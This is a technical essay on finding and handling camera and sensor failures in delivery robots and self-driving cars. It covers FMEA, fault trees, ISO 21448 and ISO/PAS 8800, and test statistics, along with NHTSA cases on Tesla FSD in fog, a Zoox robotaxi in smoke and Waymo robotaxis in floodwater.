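The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how bad a failure would be. Römer and colleagues contrast surgery, where an early warning may justify extra false alarms, with a warehouse, where a misplaced object is rarely dangerous and a person has to check each alarm. In the example with 1,000 runs, the monitor causes 49 needless stops and catches 18 failures. If all 18 warnings came in time to prevent the failures, the monitor would be worthwhile as long as a failure was more than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless stop.

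## Finding sensing hazards before a robot is deployed

Runtime monitors check robots already at work, but engineers can find many sensing hazards at the design stage, when they can still move a camera, add a sensor or rule out a route. For example, a delivery robot might drive along pavements at 1.5 metres a second. A learned controller steers it using a front camera, and an infrared depth camera triggers the brakes when something is close ahead. When the robot turns west late in the afternoon, its front camera faces the low sun.

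### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The team lists each component, the ways it could fail, the effect of each failure and how anyone would find out. For the delivery robot, some of the rows might be:

| Component | Failure | Effect | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | No image | Controller steers by black frames | Average brightness |
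| Front camera | Low sun saturates part of the image | Pedestrian disappears from the image | Count of saturated pixels |
| Camera window | Thin film of dust | Harmless in shade, a white veil in low sun | None until the robot faces the sun |
| Exposure control | Shortens the exposure for a bright sky | Shaded pavement turns almost black | Exposure time and brightness |
| Learned controller | Ignores a visible pedestrian | Robot drives on | Controller monitor, which misses some cases |

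Teams often rank the rows by a risk priority number, the product of scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The dust film might score 8 · 6 · 9 = 432 and the dead camera 8 · 2 · 1 = 16, since a dead camera is easy to detect. The product can mislead, because a rare, deadly failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets the same product, 40, as a frequent, trivial one with scores of 2, 10 and 2. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the international standard for the method, includes other ways to calculate the number. The standard covers hardware, software and human actions in any industry but gives no specific guidance for safety applications.

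A learned component can fail by giving a wrong answer while its software runs normally. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to rank such errors, for example reading a 60 km/h limit as 120. But FMEA covers failures one at a time, so it includes a combination such as dust and sun only if someone already suspected that the two were worse together.

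### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the accident, called the top event, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. IEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2006) describes two uses. A qualitative tree shows which causes matter, and a quantitative one also gives each cause a probability and calculates that of the top event. Suppose the top event is that the robot hits a pedestrian standing in its path. This happens if either

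- the brakes fail, or
- the camera system misses the pedestrian and the depth camera misses the pedestrian too.

Suppose the brakes fail in 1 of 100,000 such encounters and each camera misses 1 pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, the top event has a probability of about 11 in 100,000 (10 from joint misses and 1 from the brakes).

That figure is too low because low sun appears under both cameras at the next level of the tree. It is a common cause, like the fog that disabled camera and lidar together in an earlier example. If the robot faces low sun in 1 encounter in 50, and the sun blinds both cameras in a tenth of those, they will miss together in at least 1 encounter in 500. The team could replace the depth camera with an ultrasonic sensor, which uses sound instead of light.

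Learned components are hard to represent in a fault tree because their error rates depend on their input, whereas a part such as a brake valve may fail at a roughly constant rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) lists a sign detector's insufficient performance as a basic cause, alongside hardware failures. The example assumes a working, calibrated camera that captures the scene faithfully, an assumption that fails when the camera faces the sun.

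### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, deals with harm from a system that works as built but is not good enough, such as a robot blinded by low sun. Malfunctions are covered separately by ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars. The causes listed in SOTIF include a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, which it describes as particularly relevant to machine learning.

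The analysis separates a weakness, called a functional insufficiency, from the circumstances that expose it, called a triggering condition. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. The weakness does no harm until the car meets a slower vehicle on a curve and detects it late. For the delivery robot, the insufficiency is the limited range of brightness that the camera can record, and the triggering condition is a low sun close to the camera's line of sight.

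Low sun is unusual among triggering conditions because a developer can calculate the sun's position years ahead. At London's latitude near the equinox, the sun takes a little over an hour to sink through its last 10 degrees. The route planner can compare the sun's direction with that of each street. ISO 21448 groups remedies into changes to the system, restrictions on its use and handing over control. For low sun, the robot could have a lens hood, avoid westward streets before sunset, or stop and call a remote operator.

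Other conditions are harder to foresee. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, point out that the standard does not list every factor or give a concrete method for finding new ones. They model the known conditions in a Bayesian network, which represents which factors affect which others and how strongly. They then use hypothesis tests to select scenes for experts to examine, and the experts add any new condition they find to the network. For the robot, the experts might discover that wet pavements reflect the sun into the camera from below.

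*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) recommends adding one triggering condition at a time at first, so that the cause of any hazard is clear. That is sensible for diagnosis, but it would miss hazards that arise only when conditions combine. For example, a sensor could pass with a dusty window in the shade and with a clean window in the sun, but fail when the window is both dusty and sunlit.

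ISO 21448 also catches hazards that a malfunction analysis rates as unimportant. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that wrongly locates itself on a motorway and offers hands-off driving when it is actually on an unsuitable road nearby. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily someone can prevent the harm). This case scored 2 on each, too low for any special safety requirements. Under ISO 21448, severity and controllability scores above zero were enough to require further risk assessment. The low ISO 26262 rating depends on an attentive driver. If nobody could intervene, controllability would get the worst score, 3, and the case would move up into the lowest of the four safety classes.

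### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components. It adds a model of how AI errors arise, a method for deriving safety requirements, rules for managing data, a testing strategy and activities after release. It leaves the analysis of vehicle-level hazards to the older standards.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses the example of a network that detects road signs. One requirement is that the network correctly detects stop signs in 95 per cent of the frames where one is within 80 metres. A network could meet this target and still miss every sign in front of a low sun, if only one in 20 of those frames showed a sign there. Hawkins therefore adds a robustness requirement that accuracy must hold across ranges of six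 features: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

The data must then include every viable combination of those features. Three features have four levels each and the other three have three, giving 4³ · 3³ = 1,728 combinations. The example collection has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. One image of each kind of sign in each combination would come to 74,304 images, more than the collection has, unless many combinations were impossible or the developer merged some kinds of sign. Hawkins fills gaps with artificial images, using generative AI for glare and rain. A network that passes tests on AI-generated glare may still fail in real glare.

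Requirements can contain mistakes that are easy to miss. Abbaspour and colleagues propose that a module that checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain should be right at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. The module computes its confidence at least five times a second. If each result counts as a classification, five a second makes 180,000 in ten hours, and 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The limit of one error is 1,800 times stricter, so a team that tested only the percentage could badly misjudge the module.

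*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that no one has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles, where a slow answer could delay steering.

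### Which standards cover a delivery robot

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds, so they do not cover a small pavement robot, though its developer can still borrow their methods. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but a delivery robot does not clearly belong to either group. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists two broader documents, ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI in any sector, and ISO/TR 22100-5 on machine learning in machinery. Both are technical reports, which give guidance but set no requirements. In May 2024, ISO and IEC registered a project for a specification that would set requirements, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*.

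The car standards are changing too. ISO moved a revision of ISO 21448 to the working-draft stage in July 2026 and marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. ISO plans two full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, for definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, for general requirements. The fault tree standard dates from 2006, and BSI's *BS EN IEC 61025 Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2026) is a draft of its successor.

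### Situation coverage

A requirement such as "detect pedestrians in bad conditions" is too vague to test. In a position paper, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a way to turn camera faults into a list of specific requirements:

1. Experts list the noise factors that could degrade the camera. The paper has 22 in five groups: manufacturing differences, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with the rest of the vehicle.
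2. They divide each factor into states. A lens scratch, for instance, may be negligible, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection.
3. They combine the states within each group into a grid of situations and remove impossible combinations.
4. They attach a performance requirement to the situations in which it has to hold.

The paper gives the example of a car that must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away, under a stated set of camera conditions. The delivery robot might have to locate them from 10 metres away with a saturated sensor. If the robot passes in every situation except that one, the developer knows which restriction to impose.

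The five grids contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total. Removing impossible cases shrank only the usage grid, which would otherwise have 144. The total stays small mainly because each grid covers one group. Sensor saturation is in the environment group and dirt is in the usage group, so neither grid contains a dusty camera facing the sun. Combining all five grids would produce more than 80 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave methods for choosing the most critical ones to future work.

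They also exclude factors that only lower the frame rate or drop frames, because these do not change the content of an image. That would leave out a frozen camera feed, which did more harm than a black one in many of Suh and colleagues' tests. The expert judgements in the paper are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown that the method finds hazards that other methods miss.

### Testing combinations

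The number of cases grows quickly even in a modest test plan. If the robot's developer varies six factors (the sun's height, its direction, dirt, rain, shade and the pedestrian's clothing) at four levels each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Testing each combination once, at ten minutes per test, would take about 683 hours.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of levels from different factors at least once. Six factors with four levels each form 15 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 240 combinations to cover. One test covers 15 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and about 20 well-chosen ones are enough. Pairs are worth testing because faults interact, as the combined disturbances on LIBERO-Plus showed.

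A test plan that covers every pair of conditions can still miss a hazard that needs three, such as low sun, a dusty window and a pale coat. There are 1,280 possible three-way combinations, and 20 tests can cover at most 400 of them. A single run is weak evidence about a learned controller. If the robot misses the pedestrian in one run out of five under some pair of conditions, one test of that pair has an 80 per cent chance of missing the problem. Developers can start with pairs and then add repeated tests of the combinations that appear dangerous in the fault tree.

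### Fault injection

In fault injection, engineers introduce a fault and observe what the robot does. They can alter recorded images, change the conditions in a simulator, or disturb real hardware. The checks that ISO lists include injecting potential triggering conditions and running tests that connect the real software or electronics to a simulated world.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) moves the sun a degree at a time in the CARLA simulator and reports that small changes in the sun's height can strongly affect perception. In one of its worst cases, the sun is straight ahead of the car, but the scene also has dense fog and a deliberately altered stop sign, so an engineer cannot tell from that run how much of the failure was due to the sun. To find out, they would have to repeat the run with each of the three removed in turn.

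When a fault begins can matter as much as its type. Suh and colleagues froze the wrist camera of a simulated arm controlled by π0.5. The arm completed none of its tasks when the image froze at the start of the task, but 69.3 per cent when it froze after the gripper had closed on the object. With a frozen scene camera, success was low in both cases, at 2.7 and 6.7 per cent respectively. For the delivery robot, a test that begins in full glare could give a different result from one where the robot turns a corner into the glare, because the camera's exposure control takes time to adjust.

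Hardware tests show which simulated results also hold on a real robot. In simulation, frozen images pushed the arm's joints close to their limits far more often than black images did, but Suh and colleagues did not consistently find this on the real arm. The real tests also revealed a design weakness. With the scene camera black, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials with readings of the arm's own position and in none without them.

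Engineers could shine a bright lamp into the delivery robot's camera while a dummy crosses the robot's path. This would also test scattering in the lens and the exposure control, which a filter applied to finished images does not. Final trials at sunset would include reflections from windows and wet ground that neither the lamp nor the simulator reproduces.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

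(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from ln(20), which is 2.996. Showing that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 encounters therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 4,700 trials.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 2 per cent of the 3,000 trials took place in low sun, only 60 of them test that hazard, and the bound for low sun is about 5 per cent. Matching the overall bound in each of 20 conditions would take 60,000 trials, or 10,000 hours at ten minutes each. Trials must also be independent, so driving past the same dummy 3,000 times during one sunset would not count as 3,000 trials.

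Small tests prove little about rare failures. The real arm in Suh and colleagues' study succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Direct testing cannot feasibly show that a robot meets a very low target failure rate. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example target for a car. Demonstrating it would take 3 million kilometres without an event, or about 63 years of non-stop driving for one delivery robot. Simulated trials are quicker, but they put an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator.

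A robot that meets the safety requirement can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000, a fifth of the maximum allowed, has a 45 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

### Updates and unlisted failures

The main objection to all these methods is that a learned system can change, and can fail in ways that are not on the list. Retraining the robot's controller to handle rain could change how it reacts to glare, so strictly speaking the 3,000 trials apply only to the old version. FMEA and fault trees include only what the team thought of. ISO accepts that AI is too varied and changes too fast for ISO/PAS 8800 to set detailed requirements for processes or products.

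Tests need to be repeated after each update, but repeating them gives inadequate controllers more chances to pass by luck. A controller that fails once in 1,000 encounters has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials. If a developer tried 20 such versions, the chance that at least one would pass is 64 per cent. Hawkins's example reduces this risk by using one set of images to choose among candidate networks and another, prepared by different people, for the final check.

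Supporters of safety cases reply that no single test has to show that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the delivery robot, the top claim might be that low sun does not create an unacceptable risk to pedestrians. The supporting claims would be that the planner avoids streets facing the sun, the robot slows down when it can't avoid them, the ultrasonic sensor stops it in time, and the camera network passed its glare tests. If the developer retrains the network, only the last claim needs new evidence, provided the others do not depend on the network.

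This reply works best when the design limits what the network can do. If one network chose the route, the speed and when to brake, engineers would have to re-examine every claim after an update. Writing the argument also takes a lot of work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that engineers have to fill in and check one set of argument templates by hand, which may not be practical for systems with many learned parts.

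A safety case also has to change as evidence arrives from the field. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the argument in ISO/PAS 8800 as continuing throughout the system's life. Developers have to collect field data and review the argument periodically. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that developers also have to reapprove any modified AI system before it returns to use.

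Field monitoring can reveal failures that nobody listed, but only if something records them. A robot's log will not show a near miss with a pedestrian whom none of its sensors detected. Reports from the public, sudden stops and interventions by remote operators can provide some of the missing evidence. A fleet also gathers evidence quickly. If 100 robots each encountered two pedestrians in low sun every day, the fleet would have 3,000 such encounters in 15 days. But if an update had raised the collision rate to 1 in 300 encounters, the robots would hit about ten people in that time. This gives a developer reason to release an update to a few robots first.

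## From warning to safe response: evidence from cars on public roads

A correct alarm will not prevent a crash if it comes too late or if the car then does the wrong thing. Investigation and recall documents from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describe both kinds of failure.

### The time budget

Before a car can stop for a hazard, its software has to detect the problem, decide what to do and, if a person is in charge, warn that person. Then the driver or the software has to respond, and the brakes have to bring the car to a halt. Until the brakes come on, the car usually continues at its old speed. If all the steps before braking take t seconds, v is the speed and a is the deceleration, the stopping distance is

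v · t + v² / (2a)

This must be no longer than d, the distance at which the car can detect an obstacle. Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With a detection distance of 60 metres, a total reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the limit is 15.7 metres a second, or about 57 km/h. A car doing 80 km/h would travel 56 of the 60 metres before it began to brake, and would hit a stationary obstacle at about 76 km/h.

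The next table gives the highest safe speed for other distances and reaction times, with the same braking. A reaction time of 1 second might be realistic for a car that brakes by itself, and 5 seconds for a driver who has to look up from a phone.

| Detection distance | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 50 km/h | 33 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 60 metres | 77 km/h | 57 km/h | 37 km/h |
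| 120 metres | 117 km/h | 93 km/h | 66 km/h |

Wet roads lower these limits. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit of 57 km/h drops to 51. The detection distance may also be shorter than the visibility given in a weather report, because a network may need more contrast than the 5 per cent that defines visibility. The car has to estimate its detection distance with the same sensors that the fog has degraded.

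In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for several parts of this time budget: how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver and to decide whether to stay on, and how much time passes between the alert and the software switching off. It also asked for the maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for data on drivers' reaction times. An engineer with complete answers could calculate a safe speed for each condition.

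### Slowing, stopping, handing over or refusing to drive

Slowing down shortens both the reaction distance and the braking distance, and it is less dangerous for the traffic behind than stopping. Suppose drivers can see only 60 metres in fog. One car slows to 57 km/h, and another comes up behind it at 100 km/h. If the second driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 42 metres before the speeds match, leaving 18 metres. If the first car had stopped in its lane, the second driver would need 69 metres just to react, and would hit it at full speed.

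A car that cannot safely continue should stop, but where it stops matters. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance switched on. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public cannot tell whether poor sensor data contributed.

Slowing down needlessly also carries a risk, although the evidence suggests it is often small. *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in July, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Sudden braking in fog could be more dangerous, since the driver behind has less time to react.

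Handing control to a person takes time. If the driver needs h seconds to start braking, the warning has to come at least

h + v / (2a)

seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. At 100 km/h, the second term is 2.3 seconds. An attentive driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds therefore needs 3.8 seconds of warning, and one who takes 5 seconds needs 7.3, during which the car would cover about 200 metres. In 60-metre visibility, a car at that speed reaches an obstacle 2.2 seconds after it comes into view, so no warning about the obstacle itself can come early enough. The software has to warn the driver about the fog before there is anything to avoid.

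A handover also works only if the person can see better than the car. A driver can see past a smear on a camera lens, but in thick fog may see no further than the camera. A remote operator usually depends on the car's sensors.

An operator can also keep its cars off the road. This prevents crashes in the excluded conditions, but it requires a reliable forecast, and a car that is already out when the weather changes still has to slow down or stop somewhere. People who can't get a robotaxi may drive themselves in the same weather. An indoor robot has an easier choice because no traffic follows it. The wheeled robot in Tsai's glare tests, for example, could slow to 0.15 metres a second.

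### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It detects the road and other traffic with cameras alone. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to phase out radar, it introduced a degradation detector, software meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

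On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* identifies the victim as a pedestrian. According to NHTSA, Tesla submitted its crash report to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024, after reports of four such crashes. It first described the alleged defect as a failure of the car's controls "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. The current description is narrower and concerns a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. A car could avoid this defect by sounding an alarm in time, even if it did not slow down. However, NHTSA also asks in the July letter what braking or steering the car does before FSD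 switches off.

The investigation now covers nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the detector did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An alert just before impact can do little, because even a driver who braked instantly at 100 km/h would need 4.6 seconds to stop.

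According to Tesla's own analysis, the updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented those three, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to act. The analysis also implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Jalopnik describes as often the last step before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA plans to examine six more incidents that may be related. The agency has concerns about both the original detector and the updated one. In March it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

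The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD switched on, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles also do not give a useful crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far those cars drove on FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even a full answer would not be enough to calculate that rate.

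The July letter contains 24 requests, some of which concern how the detector works. NHTSA asks about two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, including the size of their training sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. These questions suggest that both versions are trained classifiers. NHTSA also asks about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more misses. Any alarm threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses.

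Other NHTSA requests concern the driver. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. A driver looking out of the side window could easily take longer to react to a silent yellow message. The agency also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. A driver who believes that claim has less reason to watch the road closely in fog.

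NHTSA also counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so a last-second handover does not remove the crash from the investigation. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply and could face fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer properly. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, published in the Chinese car column 试驾备忘录 (2026) and labelled as AI-generated, still described the investigation as under way on 5 December 2026.

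### The dispute over camera-only driving

Musk argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. As 试驾备忘录 summarises his position, different types of sensor can give conflicting data, and this ambiguity is riskier than relying on one type. Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. It later fitted its own high-resolution radar to some Model S and Model X cars, but abandoned it on the grounds that it added more noise than useful information.

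The conflict is real, but its effect depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose that, in glare, the cameras miss 20 per cent of stopped vehicles and the radar misses 10 per cent, while on empty road the cameras raise a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time and the radar 0.5 per cent. If their errors are independent, the possible rules perform as follows:

| Rule for braking | Vehicles missed | False alarms |
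|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone | 20% | 0.1% |
| Either sensor reports a vehicle | 2% | 0.6% |
| Both sensors report a vehicle | 28% | 0.0005% |

Braking when either sensor detects a vehicle cuts misses to a tenth but makes false alarms six times as common. This supports Musk's concern about false braking, although the car does not have to brake hard for every detection. If only the radar detects something, the car could ease off the accelerator and increase its following distance until the cameras confirm or rule out an obstacle.

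Radar could also help the degradation detector, since glare and fog affect radar much less than cameras. If radar detects a moving vehicle that the cameras don't show, the cameras may be degraded. This check would be most useful in situations like the crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead. It would help less with a pedestrian, who returns a weaker echo, or with a stopped car, whose echo is harder to distinguish from those of barriers and signs.

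Tesla's engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology report based on an Electrek story. It says Musk later wrote in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. If so, part of the dispute was about the quality of the radars on sale at the time. The report says high-resolution radars are now common.

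During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, and has asked for the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers had concluded.

Tesla's main technical answer to glare is "direct photon-counting". In April 2025, the company said this eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network reads the raw signal from each pixel, without first processing it into a picture for people to view. That could preserve faint differences in brightness that the processing would discard. But it could not recover detail from a saturated pixel, remove the random noise that scattered light adds, or restore light that fog had blocked.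 NHTSA has asked for test results and for an assessment of whether the technique would have helped in each crash.

Better control of speed may matter as much as better images. 试驾备忘录 reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, adjusted how the car controls its speed in bad weather, and that Musk endorsed an owner's account of using it in fog. Slowing down is the right kind of response, since a lower speed compensates for a shorter detection distance. However, one owner's trip is weak evidence of how reliably the car slows down, and it can do so only if it detects poor visibility.

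### A Zoox robotaxi in heavy smoke

On 20 June 2026, one of Zoox's driverless robotaxis, with nobody aboard, drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not closed off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote operator. Emergency workers then placed cones to block two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

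According to the report, the defect is that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. The car braked hard, so it did respond to something, but only once it was inside the scene.

Smoke can be harder to handle than fog because it may begin abruptly. If a car could detect obstacles only within 10 metres inside the smoke and needed 1 second to react, its safe speed would be about 23 km/h, and it would have to slow to that speed before entering. The software therefore has to recognise a bank of smoke from outside and treat it as a place where obstacles may be hidden. A monitor triggered only by degraded camera or lidar data would raise the alarm too late.

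A remote operator helped get the car out, but the report does not mention any remote help before the car stopped. Remote guidance is useful when a car is stationary and its software cannot determine where to go next. It is poorly suited to an emergency stop, because the operator would have to notice the problem, understand the scene and send a command within a second or two.

Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles. It first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released a software update on 15 July, 25 days after the incident. Zoox said the update improves the software's existing ability to detect smoke, but the recall report gives no test results. The company found no similar event in its records. However, the report does not say how often the cars had encountered heavy smoke, so it is unclear whether the software rarely failed in those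 conditions or the cars rarely encountered them.

A driverless car that stops at a fire can put people at risk if it blocks a fire engine. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation urged developers of driverless cars to find fixes for such interference with police, fire engines and ambulances. A safe response at an emergency scene must leave room for other vehicles.

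### Waymo robotaxis and floodwater

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with no passengers approached a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour (64 km/h). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but it drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

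Slowing down helps in fog because it gives the car more time to detect what is ahead, but it offers much less protection in deep water. A 2.2-tonne car with an underside of 9 square metres would begin to float when the water rose about 24 centimetres above the underside, if none leaked in. Its tyres would lose most of their grip before then, and a current could push it sideways at any driving speed. The depth of the water is also unknown when the car has to decide whether to enter.

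Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles because the vehicles might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The recall report does not explain why the problem was limited to those roads. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so the software may have required stronger evidence before stopping there.

On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and added weather restrictions as an interim remedy, to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Safety then relied less on the car responding correctly when it reached water, and more on predicting where the water would be.

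That approach failed a month later during a storm in Atlanta. On 20 May, more than 2 inches (5 centimetres) of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). According to The Next Web, the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood alert. Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on those alerts, so the restrictions did not keep its cars away from the flooding.

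Transport Topics reports that one empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". The accounts could both be true if the car stopped after entering the water, but by then it was too late for stopping to be the right decision. Waymo said that only this car needed recovery and that a handful of others were temporarily held up. It paused its service in Atlanta for a week and also suspended it in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Its San Antonio service had been suspended since late April.

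Waymo's cars have also been too cautious around water. Traffic Technology Today describes a car that stalled because of water on a road in Austin in early May, while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty. More cautious software would keep more cars out of deep water but strand more of them at shallow puddles. Better depth estimates could reduce both errors. For example, the software could estimate depth from how far the water comes up the wheels of other cars.

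On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused its service at about 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). One car still stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few lanes open to traffic (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams. Stopping protected the Oak Street car from the water, but a complete response would also have included backing away or turning round.

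The public recall documents do not record a final remedy for the flood problem. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall (2026) lists the remedy as under development. By contrast, NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a specific remedy for Waymo's separate recall over freeway construction zones. The software changes improve the recognition of construction zones and make the car slow down when it may be in one.

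### Where each chain broke

The three cases failed at different steps, and people had different opportunities to step in:

| Company | Vehicles covered | Step that failed | Who could step in | Remedy on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | About 3.2 million | Detecting poor visibility or warning in time | A driver in the car | An updated detector, which NHTSA also doubts |
| Zoox | 105 | Detecting smoke and responding before entry | Remote staff, who helped once the car had stopped | Software update |
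| Waymo | 3,791 | Choosing to stop after detecting water | The recall report mentions nobody | Limits on where and when cars drive |

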